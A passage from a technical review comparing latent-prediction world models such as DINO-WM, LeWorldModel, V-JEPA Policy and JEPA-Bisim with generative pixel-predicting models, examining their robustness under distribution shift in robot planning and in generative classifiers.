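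Zhou and colleagues also compared DINO-WM with AVDC, a 2023 diffusion model that generates images. AVDC's images looked realistic, but objects could change implausibly within a single step. A version that took actions as input drifted from the true observations over long predictions, which made it unsuitable for accurate planning. Zhou and colleagues expected that better generative models might fix these problems.

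### What later planning tests changed

Later tests cast doubt on DINO-WM's high scores. It scored 90% on Push-T with goals the agent could reach within 25 steps. When Cui and colleagues reran it on Push-T, it scored 64.0% with a planning horizon of 25 steps, 24.7% with 50 and 6.7% with 75. On the simulation platform from Maes and colleagues, it scored only 20.0% before any shift. Push-T scores therefore depend too much on the set-up to be compared across papers.

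Cui and colleagues raised their 25-step result to 77.3% by combining features from the third and twelfth layers. Using the twelfth layer's features twice, which makes the latent state larger without adding information, gave only 68.0%. Combining the layers may help because earlier layers retain detail that the final layer has lost. Terver and colleagues also improved on DINO-WM, partly by training the predictor on several steps of its own predictions. But their two main baselines, DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC, both learn by latent prediction, so the improvement isn't further evidence about pixel prediction.

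PLDM's results on new mazes don't settle the question either. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained PLDM on recordings from between 5 and 40 maze layouts and tested it on others. PLDM could navigate new layouts after training on only five, while the five competing methods failed. All of the methods could solve a maze with a fixed layout, so the others failed because the layouts were new.

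However, the five competitors are all model-free, meaning they learn to act without learning a world model, and none of them generates pixels. The experiment is good evidence that planning with a world model can help in a new maze, but a world model trained by reconstruction might have had the same advantage. PLDM also took about 100 times as long to evaluate as the model-free methods.

### Planning speed in an unfamiliar lab

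*V-JEPA 2* (2025) tests planning on real robot arms rather than in simulated mazes. Its robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC, uses a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder and learns a predictor from fewer than 62 hours of robot video. It can then plan towards a goal image without task-specific training or rewards. The reported planning time is about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a planner that uses a video generator.

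Planning a ten-action manipulation would take less than three minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 40 minutes with the generator, a fifteenfold difference that matters a great deal to anyone operating the robot. But the generator would be just as slow in a familiar lab, so distribution shift does not cause its slowness.

Speed can also affect the success rate, because a faster planner can try more candidate actions in the same time and will probably find a better one. To compare how well the two models predict an unfamiliar lab, we would need to give both planners the same number of candidates, though equal time would make more sense for deciding which one to deploy. We would also need scores from a familiar lab to calculate the relative drop in success rate.

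Terver and colleagues note that V-JEPA 2-AC beat Octo, a vision-language-action model that maps images and instructions directly to actions, at manipulating objects. This is a success for planning in latent space, but it isn't a comparison with pixel prediction.

### One robot policy with different encoders

In *V-JEPA Policy*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared encoders under seven kinds of shift. V-JEPA Policy is a world-action model, which predicts the future and generates actions without searching through candidate plans. A frozen encoder first compresses two recent frames from each camera. A predictor then uses the compressed frames and the written instruction to estimate the latent states of future frames. A third network uses the predictor's intermediate values to turn random noise into the next 32 actions. The predictor and the action network learn together from 1,693 demonstrations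 of LIBERO's simulated tasks, with one loss for the future latent states and another for the actions.

After this training, Zhang and colleagues tested the policy on LIBERO-Plus without further training. LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 variations of LIBERO tasks, with changes to the camera viewpoint, the robot's initial state, the instruction, the lighting, the textures, the sensor noise or the layout of objects. Because the policy was not trained on these variations, this is a proper test of how it performs under new conditions.

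To compare encoders, they swapped the frozen encoder and retrained the other two networks on the same demonstrations for the same number of updates. The table shows six of the eight encoders.

| Frozen encoder | Kind of pretraining | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Latent prediction on video | 97.3% | 79.3% | 18.5% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Latent prediction on video | 96.9% | 74.2% | 23.5% |
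| InternVideo3 | Video understanding | 93.1% | 68.6% | 26.3% |
| DINOv2 | Latent loss on still images | 94.9% | 67.0% | 29.4% |
| DINOv3 | Latent loss on still images | 93.4% | 64.3% | 31.1% |
| Wan 2.2 autoencoder | Pixel reconstruction | 92.6% | 46.4% | 49.9% |

All the encoders work well on the original tasks, but the policy that uses the Wan autoencoder, which comes from a video generator, succeeds half as often under shift. The results for each kind of shift help explain why.

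| Shift | V-JEPA 2.1 | DINOv2 | Wan 2.2 autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 70% | 39% | 36% |
| Initial state | 81% | 72% | 57% |
| Instruction | 65% | 54% | 45% |
| Lighting | 97% | 95% | 32% |
| Texture | 80% | 88% | 10% |
| Sensor noise | 88% | 63% | 57% |
| Layout | 79% | 73% | 73% |

The autoencoder did worst under changes in texture and lighting, but it was close to V-JEPA 2.1 when only the layout changed. This roughly fits LeCun's argument. An autoencoder has to preserve the lighting to reconstruct the image. The other two networks learned only from LIBERO's original lighting, so their training did not teach them to ignore that part of the latent state. V-JEPA 2.1 had presumably learned to give less weight to lighting while training on more varied videos. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest that reconstruction may preserve details of appearance that are of little use for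 control.

InternVideo3 scored only half a point more than the autoencoder on LIBERO but 22 points more on LIBERO-Plus, so the autoencoder's weakness under shift doesn't simply reflect lower general quality. It is harder to say whether V-JEPA has positive effective robustness. No other kind of encoder matches the V-JEPA encoders on LIBERO, so we can't tell how much of their lead under shift comes from being better in general.

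A model can be robust to new lighting and textures without being trained to predict video. DINOv2, which learned from still images, did almost as well as V-JEPA 2.1 under new lighting and better with new textures. V-JEPA 2.1's biggest advantages over DINOv2 were under new viewpoints and sensor noise.

The comparison's main weakness is that the Wan autoencoder doesn't represent generative pretraining very well. Zhang and colleagues used only the part of the video generator that compresses frames, not the part that makes predictions. The autoencoder also has about half as many parameters as the V-JEPA encoders in the table, and it outputs 48 numbers per image position, compared with 1,024 for V-JEPA. VideoMAE would have been a closer match for V-JEPA.

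The ranking of latent encoders is not very stable either. Under sensor noise, V-JEPA 2.1 scored 88% here, compared with 70% for V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2 did better in Yeom and colleagues' probes, though they used a smaller V-JEPA 2.1. Terver and colleagues, who also tested V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, found that DINO encoders worked best for planning in both simulated navigation and real manipulation.

Zhang and colleagues partly isolated the effect of the latent loss by keeping the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder and the full architecture but setting the weight of the future-prediction loss to zero. Success fell from 97.3% to 91.7% on LIBERO and from 79.3% to 68.8% on LIBERO-Plus, so learning to predict future latent states helped more under shift than on the original tasks. However, they compared latent prediction only with no future prediction, not with predicting future pixels using the same network. Each result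 also comes from a single training seed.

### V-JEPA Policy against complete generators

Zhang and colleagues also compared V-JEPA Policy with two policies built on complete generative models. FastWAM starts from a video generator, and ImageWAM starts from an image-editing model. All three policies trained on LIBERO for the same number of epochs.

| Policy | Parameters | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Relative drop |
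|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA Policy | 0.9 billion | 97.3% | 79.3% | 18.5% |
| V-JEPA Policy, pretrained predictor | 0.9 billion | 98.7% | 91.5% | 7.3% |
| ImageWAM | 4.5 billion | 98.4% | 83.1% | 15.5% |
| FastWAM | 6 billion | 97.6% | 51.5% | 47.2% |

ImageWAM did better under shift than the basic V-JEPA Policy, and its performance fell by a smaller proportion. It led on six of the seven kinds of shift, including lighting, texture and sensor noise, so generative pretraining doesn't have to make a policy fragile when appearances change. Its largest lead, 91% to 65%, was on reworded instructions, which have little to do with visual detail. V-JEPA Policy led only when the robot started in an unusual position, by 81% to 50%.

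The gap between the two generative policies is much larger than the gap between ImageWAM and V-JEPA Policy. We can therefore infer little about how a policy will handle LIBERO-Plus from the fact that it started from a generative model.

The version of V-JEPA Policy with a pretrained predictor did best of all. Zhang and colleagues pretrained the predictor on videos and instructions from DROID, without the action labels. This raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 79.3% to 91.5%, with some of the largest gains on instructions and textures. Training the basic version for almost three times as many updates on LIBERO raised success to only 81.6%.

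This is in one way a fairer comparison for ImageWAM, since both models have now learned something about how scenes change before the training being compared. But DROID consists entirely of robot videos, which are unusually relevant to the test. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a pixel predictor on the same videos, so we don't know how much of the gain depends on predicting latent states.

The researchers also tested the policies on a real two-armed robot, which had to clear a table in one task and put a saucer in a rack in the other. Each policy made 20 attempts at each task. The basic V-JEPA Policy succeeded in 18 of its 40 attempts, FastWAM in 19, and V-JEPA Policy with the pretrained predictor in 32. The training schedules differed. The researchers kept the lighting constant and returned the objects to their standard positions before each attempt, so FastWAM's similar score to the basic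 V-JEPA Policy doesn't contradict its poor result on LIBERO-Plus, which varied lighting and object positions, among other things.

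## How much do latent world models lose under shift, and what reduces the loss?

The basic V-JEPA Policy kept about four-fifths of its success on LIBERO-Plus. Latent world models that search for actions have lost far more, sometimes when only the background colour changed. Maes and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, using their *stable-worldmodel* platform to change Push-T one feature at a time.

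### Two different baselines

On the standard Push-T test, LeWorldModel succeeds in 94% of episodes, PLDM in 78% and DINO-WM in 92%. In the experiment that changes features of the scene, they score only 50.8%, 50.8% and 20.0% even with the scene unchanged.

The gap comes from the recordings that supply the starts and goals. For each episode, the evaluator picks a recorded trajectory, starts the agent in a state from that trajectory, and gives the model the image from 25 steps later as its goal. The agent has 50 steps to reach it. The standard test uses expert recordings, like those in the training data, while the other experiment uses recordings of a random policy, so even its "unshifted" baseline differs from the training data in behaviour policy.

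The table gives success rates in percent. Every row after the first uses random-policy recordings. The anchor is a green T fixed on the canvas.

| What changes | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, expert recordings | 94 | 78 | 92 |
| Nothing, random-policy recordings | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Canvas colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Anchor colour | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| Agent colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
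| Agent size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Agent shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Agent velocity | 16 | 16 | 14 |

Across the 13 features that Maes and colleagues changed, LeWorldModel and PLDM both average 18.6%, and DINO-WM averages 12.9%. Of these changes, changing the canvas colour hurt LeWorldModel and PLDM the most, although the colour doesn't affect how the block moves. The canvas is white in the original task, so this result is an example of the white wall problem in a trained model.

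A finer test on LeWorldModel gave similar results. Its success stayed high on backgrounds close to white and held up fairly well on green ones, but collapsed on stronger reds, blues and purples. Maes and colleagues think that green is an exception because the training images contain a green anchor, and that the model relies on particular contrasts between foreground and background. When they covered parts of the image with solid squares, a few squares did little harm, but success fell quickly as they added more.

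### Why DINO-WM's small drops show little

DINO-WM's score fell 78% between expert and random-policy recordings, before any colour changed, compared with 46% for LeWorldModel and 35% for PLDM. DINO-WM looks like the most robust of the three only when the relative drop is measured from that lower score. A new anchor colour then doesn't lower its score and a new agent colour lowers it by 10%, while LeWorldModel loses 72% and 76%. Measured from the expert test to the recoloured canvas, all three models lose around 90%.

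A score of 20% may also come largely from easy episodes. If the goal in a tenth of the episodes is so close to the start that almost any plan succeeds, those successes would remain under every change of colour. They would make up half of DINO-WM's score but only a fifth of LeWorldModel's, so DINO-WM would appear more robust without perceiving the scene any better.

Maes and colleagues ran 50 episodes for the standard test but don't state the number for the experiment that changes features. One score, 50.8%, can't come from 50 episodes, which only allow multiples of 2%. It matches 130 successes out of 256, the number of episodes they used in a related analysis of random-policy recordings. All the other scores in the experiment are multiples of 2%, so they probably come from 50 episodes each. If so, DINO-WM's fall from 20% to 18% under a new block colour is a difference of one episode.

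This experiment shows that three latent world models are fragile, but it doesn't show that latent prediction makes them more fragile than pixel prediction would, because it includes no model trained on pixels.

### Why prediction error doesn't identify failed plans

Maes and colleagues tested whether plans fail when the world model predicts badly, using LeWorldModel and PLDM on 256 trajectories in each of four settings: expert recordings from training, expert recordings held out from training, random-policy recordings, and random-policy recordings with all the features changed at once. Prediction error rose as the settings moved further from training, but within each setting, successful and failed plans had largely overlapping errors.

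This can happen in at least two ways. First, a planner only needs to rank its candidate plans correctly. Suppose two plans would end at distances 1 and 3 from the goal. If the model estimates 6 and 8, its errors are large, but the planner still picks the better plan. If the model estimates 2.1 and 1.9, its errors are much smaller, but the planner picks the worse one.

Second, prediction error compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the actual frame. If a new canvas colour makes the encoder misplace the block in every frame, the two can agree while both are wrong. In the extreme case, a collapsed encoder gives every frame the same latent state, so the prediction error is zero but the plans are useless. Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, are the main cause of failure. A low prediction error therefore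 isn't evidence that a plan will work.

### Merging states that behave alike

Several groups have tried to repair latent world models while keeping the latent prediction loss. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts et al., 2026) adds a second encoder that compresses the output of DINO-WM's frozen encoder from 384 numbers per image patch to 32, and the predictor works on the compressed version.

The second encoder learns partly from bisimulation, which merges states that lead to similar futures. During training, the method takes two unrelated moments from the recordings, with compressed latent states w and w′ and actions a and a′. The predictor T estimates the next state for each, and the loss includes the term

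(‖w − w′‖ − γ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖)²

where γ is a number below 1. This term pulls two states together if the predictor expects them to lead to similar places. Toso and colleagues leave out the usual comparison of rewards, so their method can use the same reward-free recordings as other latent world models.

Leaving out rewards creates a problem, however. For the term to be exactly zero for every pair, distances between states would have to grow by a factor of 1/γ at each step, or all be zero. Latent states within a bounded region can't keep moving apart, so the term reaches zero only if the encoder maps every state to the same point. A variance penalty has to prevent this collapse, so it also influences what the encoder keeps. Toso and colleagues noticed that the direction in which DINOv2's features vary most mainly encodes background and layout. They designed the penalty to preserve variance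 in other directions, and so built some of their own knowledge of what is irrelevant into the loss.

They tested the model on PointMaze, a navigation task, with changes that appeared only at test time. They also trained an ordinary DINO-WM with domain randomisation, changing the background colours or adding colour gradients in 40% of the training data. The table shows success rates calculated from the relative drops they report. Each rate comes from 50 episodes.

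| Test condition | DINO-WM | DINO-WM with randomised backgrounds | JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 82% | 78% |
| Slight change | 72% | 82% | 80% |
| Colour gradient | 60% | 82% | 76% |
| Large colour change | 56% | 68% | 86% |
| Large colour gradient | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Moving dots | 78% | 82% | 82% |

JEPA-Bisim did as well on average under the changes as without them. It scored higher under a large colour change, but only by four episodes, so it probably isn't really better there. Randomising the training backgrounds reduced DINO-WM's average relative drop from 21.5% to 7.8% without altering the model. Some of that improvement is on variation that the randomised training data already covered, but the success rate also rose from 48% to 64% on the large gradient, which lay outside the randomised range.

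It isn't obvious why bisimulation helps with these backgrounds. The changes appeared only at test time, so the loss never compared the same maze against two backgrounds and couldn't directly train the encoder to treat them as equivalent. The pretrained image features probably matter a lot. When Toso and colleagues trained the visual encoder from scratch, the average drop was 29.4%, larger than ordinary DINO-WM's, and success fell by 62% under the large colour change.

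Their theorem doesn't fill this gap, because it assumes that the encoder approximately preserves bisimulation distances for all inputs, which is what we would want to prove for a background the encoder has never seen. Under that assumption, two states separated by a bisimulation distance d have planning costs that differ by at most 8HTd, where T is the number of steps and H is a limit on the length of the latent vectors.

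On Push-T, with only 1,000 training samples, JEPA-Bisim scored 36% in the original scene and DINO-WM scored 48%. Averaged over the same five kinds of change, JEPA-Bisim scored 33% and DINO-WM 25%. JEPA-Bisim's advantage under these changes holds for both relative and absolute scores, unlike the advantage suggested by DINO-WM's small drops in the earlier experiment. But JEPA-Bisim would be the better model to deploy only if such changes were common enough to make up for its lower score in the original scene.

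### Separating what the agent controls

*CF-JEPA* divides LeWorldModel's latent state of 192 numbers into 128 for things the agent controls and 64 for everything else. One predictor receives the action and predicts the first part, while a second predicts the rest without the action.

Two further losses enforce the division. The first trains a network to identify the action from successive values of the controllable part. The second trains another network to identify the action from the uncontrollable part, and trains the encoder to make that network fail. SIGReg still guards against collapse, and the planner uses only the controllable part.

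In this case, the disturbance was present in training. The researchers added two coloured rectangles that slide along the edges of the image at constant speed, without covering the task. They compared the model with LeWorldModel and with the Sensorimotor World Model (SMWM), which replaces SIGReg with the task of identifying actions. The first number in each table cell is the success rate after training and testing without rectangles, and the second is the rate with them in both. The rates without rectangles for LeWorldModel and SMWM come from their original papers.

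| Task | LeWorldModel | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 86% / 7% | 66% / 10% | 61% / 48% |
| Push-T | 96% / 1% | 83% / 86% | 78% / 87% |
| OGBench Cube | 74% / 42% | 84% / 84% | 81% / 85% |
| TwoRoom | 87% / 33% | 99% / 98% | 95% / 95% |

LeWorldModel's scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that latent prediction trains a model to ignore irrelevant detail in its training data. A likely explanation is that the rectangles move steadily, which makes them easy to predict, like a static background. On Reacher, the effective number of directions in which LeWorldModel's latent states varied fell from 48 to about 2, even though SIGReg is supposed to keep those states spread out.

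With two rectangles, SMWM matched CF-JEPA on every task except Reacher. Most of the improvement over LeWorldModel on the other three tasks can therefore come from identifying actions, without dividing the latent state. Dividing the state helped more as the researchers added rectangles. With 64 rectangles on Push-T, CF-JEPA succeeded 57% of the time and SMWM 27%. With 32 in TwoRoom, the rates were 82% and 46%.

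The cube scores need a different interpretation because a model can keep its full score without perceiving the robot. The actions in that task move the gripper directly, so the planner can succeed if it has a good latent state for the goal, whatever the camera currently shows. Success didn't change even when the researchers moved the camera so that the robot was out of view.

A reaching task tested perception properly because the model had to work out the arm's position from the image. With 16 rectangles in view, CF-JEPA brought the cube to within 2 cm of the goal in 35% of episodes, compared with 22% for SMWM and 21% for LeWorldModel. With a 6 cm threshold, CF-JEPA and SMWM were close, at 83% and 79%.

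CF-JEPA also does worse in clean scenes, trailing LeWorldModel by 25 points on Reacher and 18 on Push-T. The researchers suspect that SIGReg forces the model to fill both parts of the latent state. Ordinary Push-T has nothing uncontrollable to put in the second part, so useful information may end up there, where the planner can't use it. In support of this, a CF-JEPA trained with rectangles scored 87% on clean Push-T, compared with 78% for one trained on clean images. Going from rectangles to clean images is a distribution shift, but an easier one than training on clean images and adding the rectangles only at test time.

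### Predicting the whole trajectory at once

LeWorldModel predicts one step ahead and feeds each prediction back in to get the next, so an error in the first step affects all the later ones. *Flow-JEPA* (Huo, Song and Luo, 2026) instead predicts five future latent states together, using flow matching, a close relative of diffusion.

Let Z be the true sequence of future latent states and Z₀ a sequence of random noise. Training picks a time τ between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

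Z_τ = (1 − τ)Z₀ + τZ

A network v takes this mixture, the current latent state and the planned actions, and estimates the direction from the noise to the true future. Its loss is ‖v − (Z − Z₀)‖². To predict, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the estimated direction in eight small steps. The technique comes from generative modelling, but the model still counts as latent prediction because its loss is computed on latent states.

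The researchers added a patch of random pixel noise to the background only at test time, but Flow-JEPA had trained with a related disturbance, noise in its latent trajectories. The table gives success rates without and with the patch. LeWorldModel's rates without the patch come from its original paper. The researchers ran 50 episodes for each of the other task scores.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Flow-JEPA |
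|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87% → 76% | 100% → 96% |
| Reacher | 86% → 74% | 90% → 90% |
| Push-T | 96% → 58% | 96% → 90% |
| OGBench Cube | 74% → 58% | 82% → 66% |
| Mean | 86% → 67% | 92% → 86% |

Push-T is the most informative task because both models score 96% on clean images, so Flow-JEPA's advantage under noise can't come from better performance in general. It doesn't come from extra planning either, because LeWorldModel used three times as many planning iterations in the main comparison. When both models used 10 iterations, Flow-JEPA scored 90% under noise and LeWorldModel scored 60%.

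Flow-JEPA also used a frozen encoder on Push-T, taken from a model trained with ordinary step-by-step prediction, so flow matching couldn't have trained this encoder to filter out the noise. The improvement probably came from the predictor, which handled the disturbed latent states better. In LeCun's argument, robustness comes instead from the encoder, which removes the detail before it reaches the predictor.

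The benefit was less general than the mean suggests. On the cube task, both models lost 16 points under noise, so Flow-JEPA scored higher with noise only because it scored higher without it. On Push-T, the researchers used a smaller patch than on other tasks because the larger one left LeWorldModel close to random performance. They also varied Flow-JEPA's starting noise, connections between future steps and encoder initialisation across tasks.

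Huo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of predicting the steps together from the effect of training with noise. A step-by-step predictor trained on noisy latent states would be a useful control. If it did equally well, the robustness would come from training on noise rather than from flow matching.

### Updating the model while it works

All of these methods keep the model fixed once training ends. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *AdaJEPA*, with LeCun again among the authors, let it continue to learn during an episode:

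1. The planner chooses actions with the current model.
2. The robot carries out the first few and records the next image.
3. The model compares its prediction with the latent state of that image and takes one gradient step to reduce the error, using up to five recent transitions.
4. The planner makes a new plan with the updated model.

By default, only the last layers of the encoder and predictor change. Each episode begins with a fresh copy of the original model. The original training doesn't include the disturbances, but the model starts training on them with the first update. This test therefore measures how fast a model can adapt, whereas the other tests measure what it can already handle.

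To test physical shifts, the researchers changed the mass or damping in PointMaze. They also tested separate models on maze layouts that were not in the training data. The table gives success rates with a sampling search like LeWorldModel's, averaged over three sets of 50 episodes.

| Test condition | No updates | Last predictor layer and last encoder layer | First predictor layer and last encoder layer |
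|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar physics | 84.0% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| One-fifth of the mass | 82.0% | 86.7% | 82.7% |
| 20 times the damping | 76.0% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
| New maze layouts | 49.3% | 55.3% | 70.7% |

The physical changes reduced performance only slightly even without updates, so these results don't show that adaptation can correct a model whose physics is badly wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can partly infer the new dynamics from its history of three frames. Such inference would help with a change in friction or mass in a way that discarding visual detail can't. Adaptation helps much more on new layouts, but the gain depends on which predictor layer the researchers update, and the best layer varied between environments.

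To test visual shifts, the researchers trained the model on Push-T in its normal colours, then blurred the test images, added salt-and-pepper noise, darkened the scene, or turned the block, anchor or agent red. Adaptation clearly helped with blur, noise and darkness, but only modestly when the block or anchor turned red, probably because the model uses colour to distinguish the movable block from the fixed anchor. The researchers think such changes may require data augmentation or an explicit invariance loss.

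Adaptation also nearly doubled success with blocks of unfamiliar shapes. But it raised success by over 20 points on shapes from the training data too, because a model trained on four shapes can specialise in the one used in the current task. Much of the benefit of adaptation is therefore a general improvement in performance, which also helps under shift.

The best part of the model to update depended on the type of shift. For new shapes, updating only the predictor worked about as well as updating both the predictor and the encoder. Updating only the predictor was less effective for visual and layout shifts, because part of the error was already in the latent state the predictor received.

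Each update reduces prediction error, which Maes and colleagues found doesn't separate successful plans from failed ones. Their finding compares different episodes under one fixed model, so it is compatible with these results. Correcting a model's errors in a particular scene can improve its plans there, even if the size of the error doesn't reliably predict which scenes its plans will fail in.

The computation takes only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds per new plan. The bigger concern for a real robot may be that it has to act before the model can learn from the result, so its first actions still rely on the original model, which may be wrong.

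### More variety or more data?

Wang and colleagues also found that training on more block shapes helped modestly even when the total amount of data stayed the same. With adaptation, a model trained on 16,000 trajectories across four shapes succeeded with new shapes 51.9% of the time, compared with 45.8% for a model trained on the same number of trajectories from a single shape.

A single-author preprint on driving reports a similar pattern for transfer to new cities, where the geographic diversity of the training data mattered more than its volume. This may be because extra hours in a familiar city mostly repeat the same kinds of streets and buildings, while data from a second city shows the model which of those features can change. The preprint is weaker evidence than a replicated result would be.

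Adaptation can partly make up for missing data. A model trained on 1,000 trajectories of one shape succeeded with that shape 28.1% of the time without adaptation and 60.8% with it. A model trained on 16 times as many trajectories reached 43.5% without adaptation. Wang and colleagues expect adaptation to fall short when a new environment requires features that the original training didn't cover.

### What supplied the robustness?

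A latent loss is not enough to make a world model robust. LeWorldModel was trained with one and still failed on a coloured canvas and on rectangles that it had seen throughout training. The models that did better also used a latent loss, but their advantage came from other sources, such as varied backgrounds, pretrained image features, identifying actions, training the predictor on noise, or learning from the test environment.

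Most of these additions don't require a latent loss, although they may work well because the model already predicts in latent space. A generative model can train on randomised backgrounds. The encoder inside a pixel model can learn to identify actions, or to give similar latent states to situations that lead to similar outcomes. A pixel model can also adapt during an episode, because the next camera image is the target for its loss.

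None of these four repair studies applied the same additions to a latent model and a generative model trained on the same data, so we can't tell from them whether latent prediction makes the additions more effective.

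## Where has generative pretraining generalised well?

So far, generative models have mostly appeared as baselines in experiments designed to test latent prediction. Researchers who build on generative models have also found evidence that these models generalise, some of it under conditions much harder than a change in canvas colour.

### The case for predicting pixels

animajumdar, a robotics researcher, found the arguments for latent world models convincing before working with video generators. *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* explains the change of mind.

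One reason is that the task is unambiguous. A video model has to output the next frames, and we can compare them with the real ones. An instruction to predict whatever is predictable leaves open what to keep. With pixels, nobody has to decide in advance which details matter. This is useful for a robot whose future tasks are unknown and may depend on a detail such as the gripper's rotation angle, which LeWorldModel's latent states had almost lost. (A pixel loss has preferences of its own, though, as with the bright trees in the linear example.)

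Video generators also learn from a very wide range of footage, although latent prediction can use broad data too, as V-JEPA 2 does. animajumdar argues mainly that film-makers and social media companies will pay for better generators whether or not roboticists need them. In their survey, Wang and colleagues classified 100 of 163 implementation papers as autoregressive or diffusion models and 5 as JEPAs, but they were mainly looking for models that generate observations.

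People can also inspect a generated video. A developer can generate several, ask a vision-language model to score them, and discard any with errors, such as a vanishing cup. This could help under distribution shift, where latent world models' prediction error didn't distinguish successful plans from failed ones. But a video doesn't directly give an object's mass or exact position. Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of the 163 papers offered a way to query such quantities while the model runs.

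Finally, a video model can serve as a simulator for testing robot policies. Most policies take camera images as input, so the simulator has to output complete images. An evaluator can edit an unfamiliar object or background into a real image, then use the video model to predict what happens as the policy acts. This makes it much easier to test a policy under shift, but the test's accuracy depends on how well the model predicts what happens in the edited scene.

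The same essay lists serious weaknesses. Objects duplicate, disappear or change shape, sometimes after another object has hidden them, and quality is hard to maintain beyond 20 to 30 seconds. animajumdar would bet on JEPAs becoming a critical component of robot world models over about five years, because their benefits should show on longer tasks. The case for pixels is therefore mostly practical and short-term, and it includes no measurement of how much performance either kind of model loses under shift.

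### Classifying with a generative model

Image and text classification provide such measurements. An ordinary classifier is discriminative: it takes an input x and directly estimates the probability of each label y. A generative classifier learns how probable the input is under each label, p(x | y), and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y)

Suppose a model assigns a comment a log probability of −120 given the label "toxic" and −123 given the label "not toxic", and both labels are equally common. The odds that the comment is toxic are e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, so the classifier labels it toxic.

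Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers for text and images. For text, they put a class token at the start of each training example and trained a language model as usual. To classify a new text, they ran the model once with each class token and chose the class with the lowest next-token loss. For images, they trained a diffusion model that takes the class as an input. To classify a new image, they added noise to it, had the model estimate that noise under each class, and chose the class with the lowest average error over several noise samples.

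The researchers tested these classifiers on five standard benchmarks for distribution shift. In Waterbirds, the background usually matches the type of bird, but the hardest test group breaks this pattern. In CelebA, the task is to identify blond hair, and very few of the blond people in the training data are men. The baselines were a standard classifier and three methods designed to reduce reliance on misleading cues. The researchers trained all the models from scratch and didn't use the shifted data to choose settings.

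The table shows percent accuracy on familiar data, then under shift. The fourth column gives whichever of the three special methods did best under shift.

| Benchmark | Shifted test | Standard classifier | Best special method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group of birds and backgrounds | 88.8 → 32.2 | 88.1 → 32.9 | 96.8 → 79.4 |
| CelebA | Worst group by hair colour and gender | 92.4 → 50.5 | 94.1 → 68.9 | 91.2 → 69.4 |
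| Camelyon | Tissue images from a new hospital | 95.2 → 78.3 | 95.2 → 78.3 | 98.3 → 90.8 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from other years, worst region | 51.1 → 27.5 | 52.1 → 31.8 | 62.8 → 35.8 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 90.6 → 53.3 | 90.1 → 58.1 | 79.8 → 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best under shift on all five datasets, but on CelebA it beat the best specialised method by only half a point. On CivilComments it gained 3 points in the worst group but lost 10 on familiar data, so a website might reasonably prefer the discriminative model.

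Li, Kumar and Pathak also looked for effective robustness by plotting shifted accuracy against familiar accuracy for many training runs. On CelebA and CivilComments, generative classifiers did better under shift than discriminative ones with the same familiar accuracy. Camelyon may show the same pattern, but its results are noisy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, both kinds of classifier followed the same line, with the generative ones higher on both measures. The Waterbirds result, the most striking in the table, therefore reflects a better model overall rather than effective robustness.

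Blond men are rare in CelebA's training data, while Camelyon's training data contains no images from the test hospital. The 12-point gain on Camelyon is therefore the clearest evidence here about generalisation to conditions absent from training.

### Why modelling everything might help

A discriminative classifier can stop learning too early. If the background of a bird photo is enough for it to give the correct label a probability of 99%, its loss on that image is only 0.01, and training does almost nothing to make it use the bird as well. It then memorises the few images whose background is misleading. A generative classifier has to model the bird whatever the background, because every part of the image contributes to its loss.

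To test this explanation on CivilComments, Li, Kumar and Pathak measured the size of the gradients (the signals that change a model's weights) from typical and atypical comments. In the discriminative classifier, the gradient from typical comments soon vanished, and the gradient from atypical ones eventually decayed too. In the generative classifier, both gradients stayed at similar levels and grew slightly.

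A classifier can model both cues and still rely on one more than the other. The researchers illustrate this with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier. When features are independent within each class, it weights each feature by the difference between the class averages divided by the variance within a class.

In their toy dataset, the true cue averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time. If the shortcut is always +1 or −1, its class averages are ±0.8 and its variance is 0.36. With unlimited data, the weights are:

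- true cue: 2 / 0.0225 = 89
- shortcut: 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4

When the two cues disagree, the prediction almost always follows the true one. The generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut with as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression, its discriminative equivalent, needed thousands before it stopped putting significant weight on it.

The advantage depends on the true cue being consistent. If its standard deviation rises to 0.6, its weight falls to 5.6, and the classifier gets about 37% of the disagreements wrong. In experiments with that setting, the generative method did worse than logistic regression both with and without the shift. In the same calculation, a shortcut that never fails in training has zero variance, so its weight grows without limit. A generative classifier trained only on waterbirds in front of water would therefore be likely to rely on the water.

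In these results, having to model the whole input makes the model more robust, because training continues after it has found one easy cue. This contrasts with LeCun's premise that having to model irrelevant detail harms a model, but both effects can occur. A small model may use up its capacity on the background and fail to represent the bird. A large model may have enough capacity for both, but still ignore the bird if the background alone is enough to meet its training objective.

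Latent prediction could suffer from either problem. The JEPAs that encoded a static background and missed the moving dot resemble a classifier that relies only on the background. But the baselines on these five benchmarks were all discriminative, so the results don't show that generative models are more robust than latent predictors.

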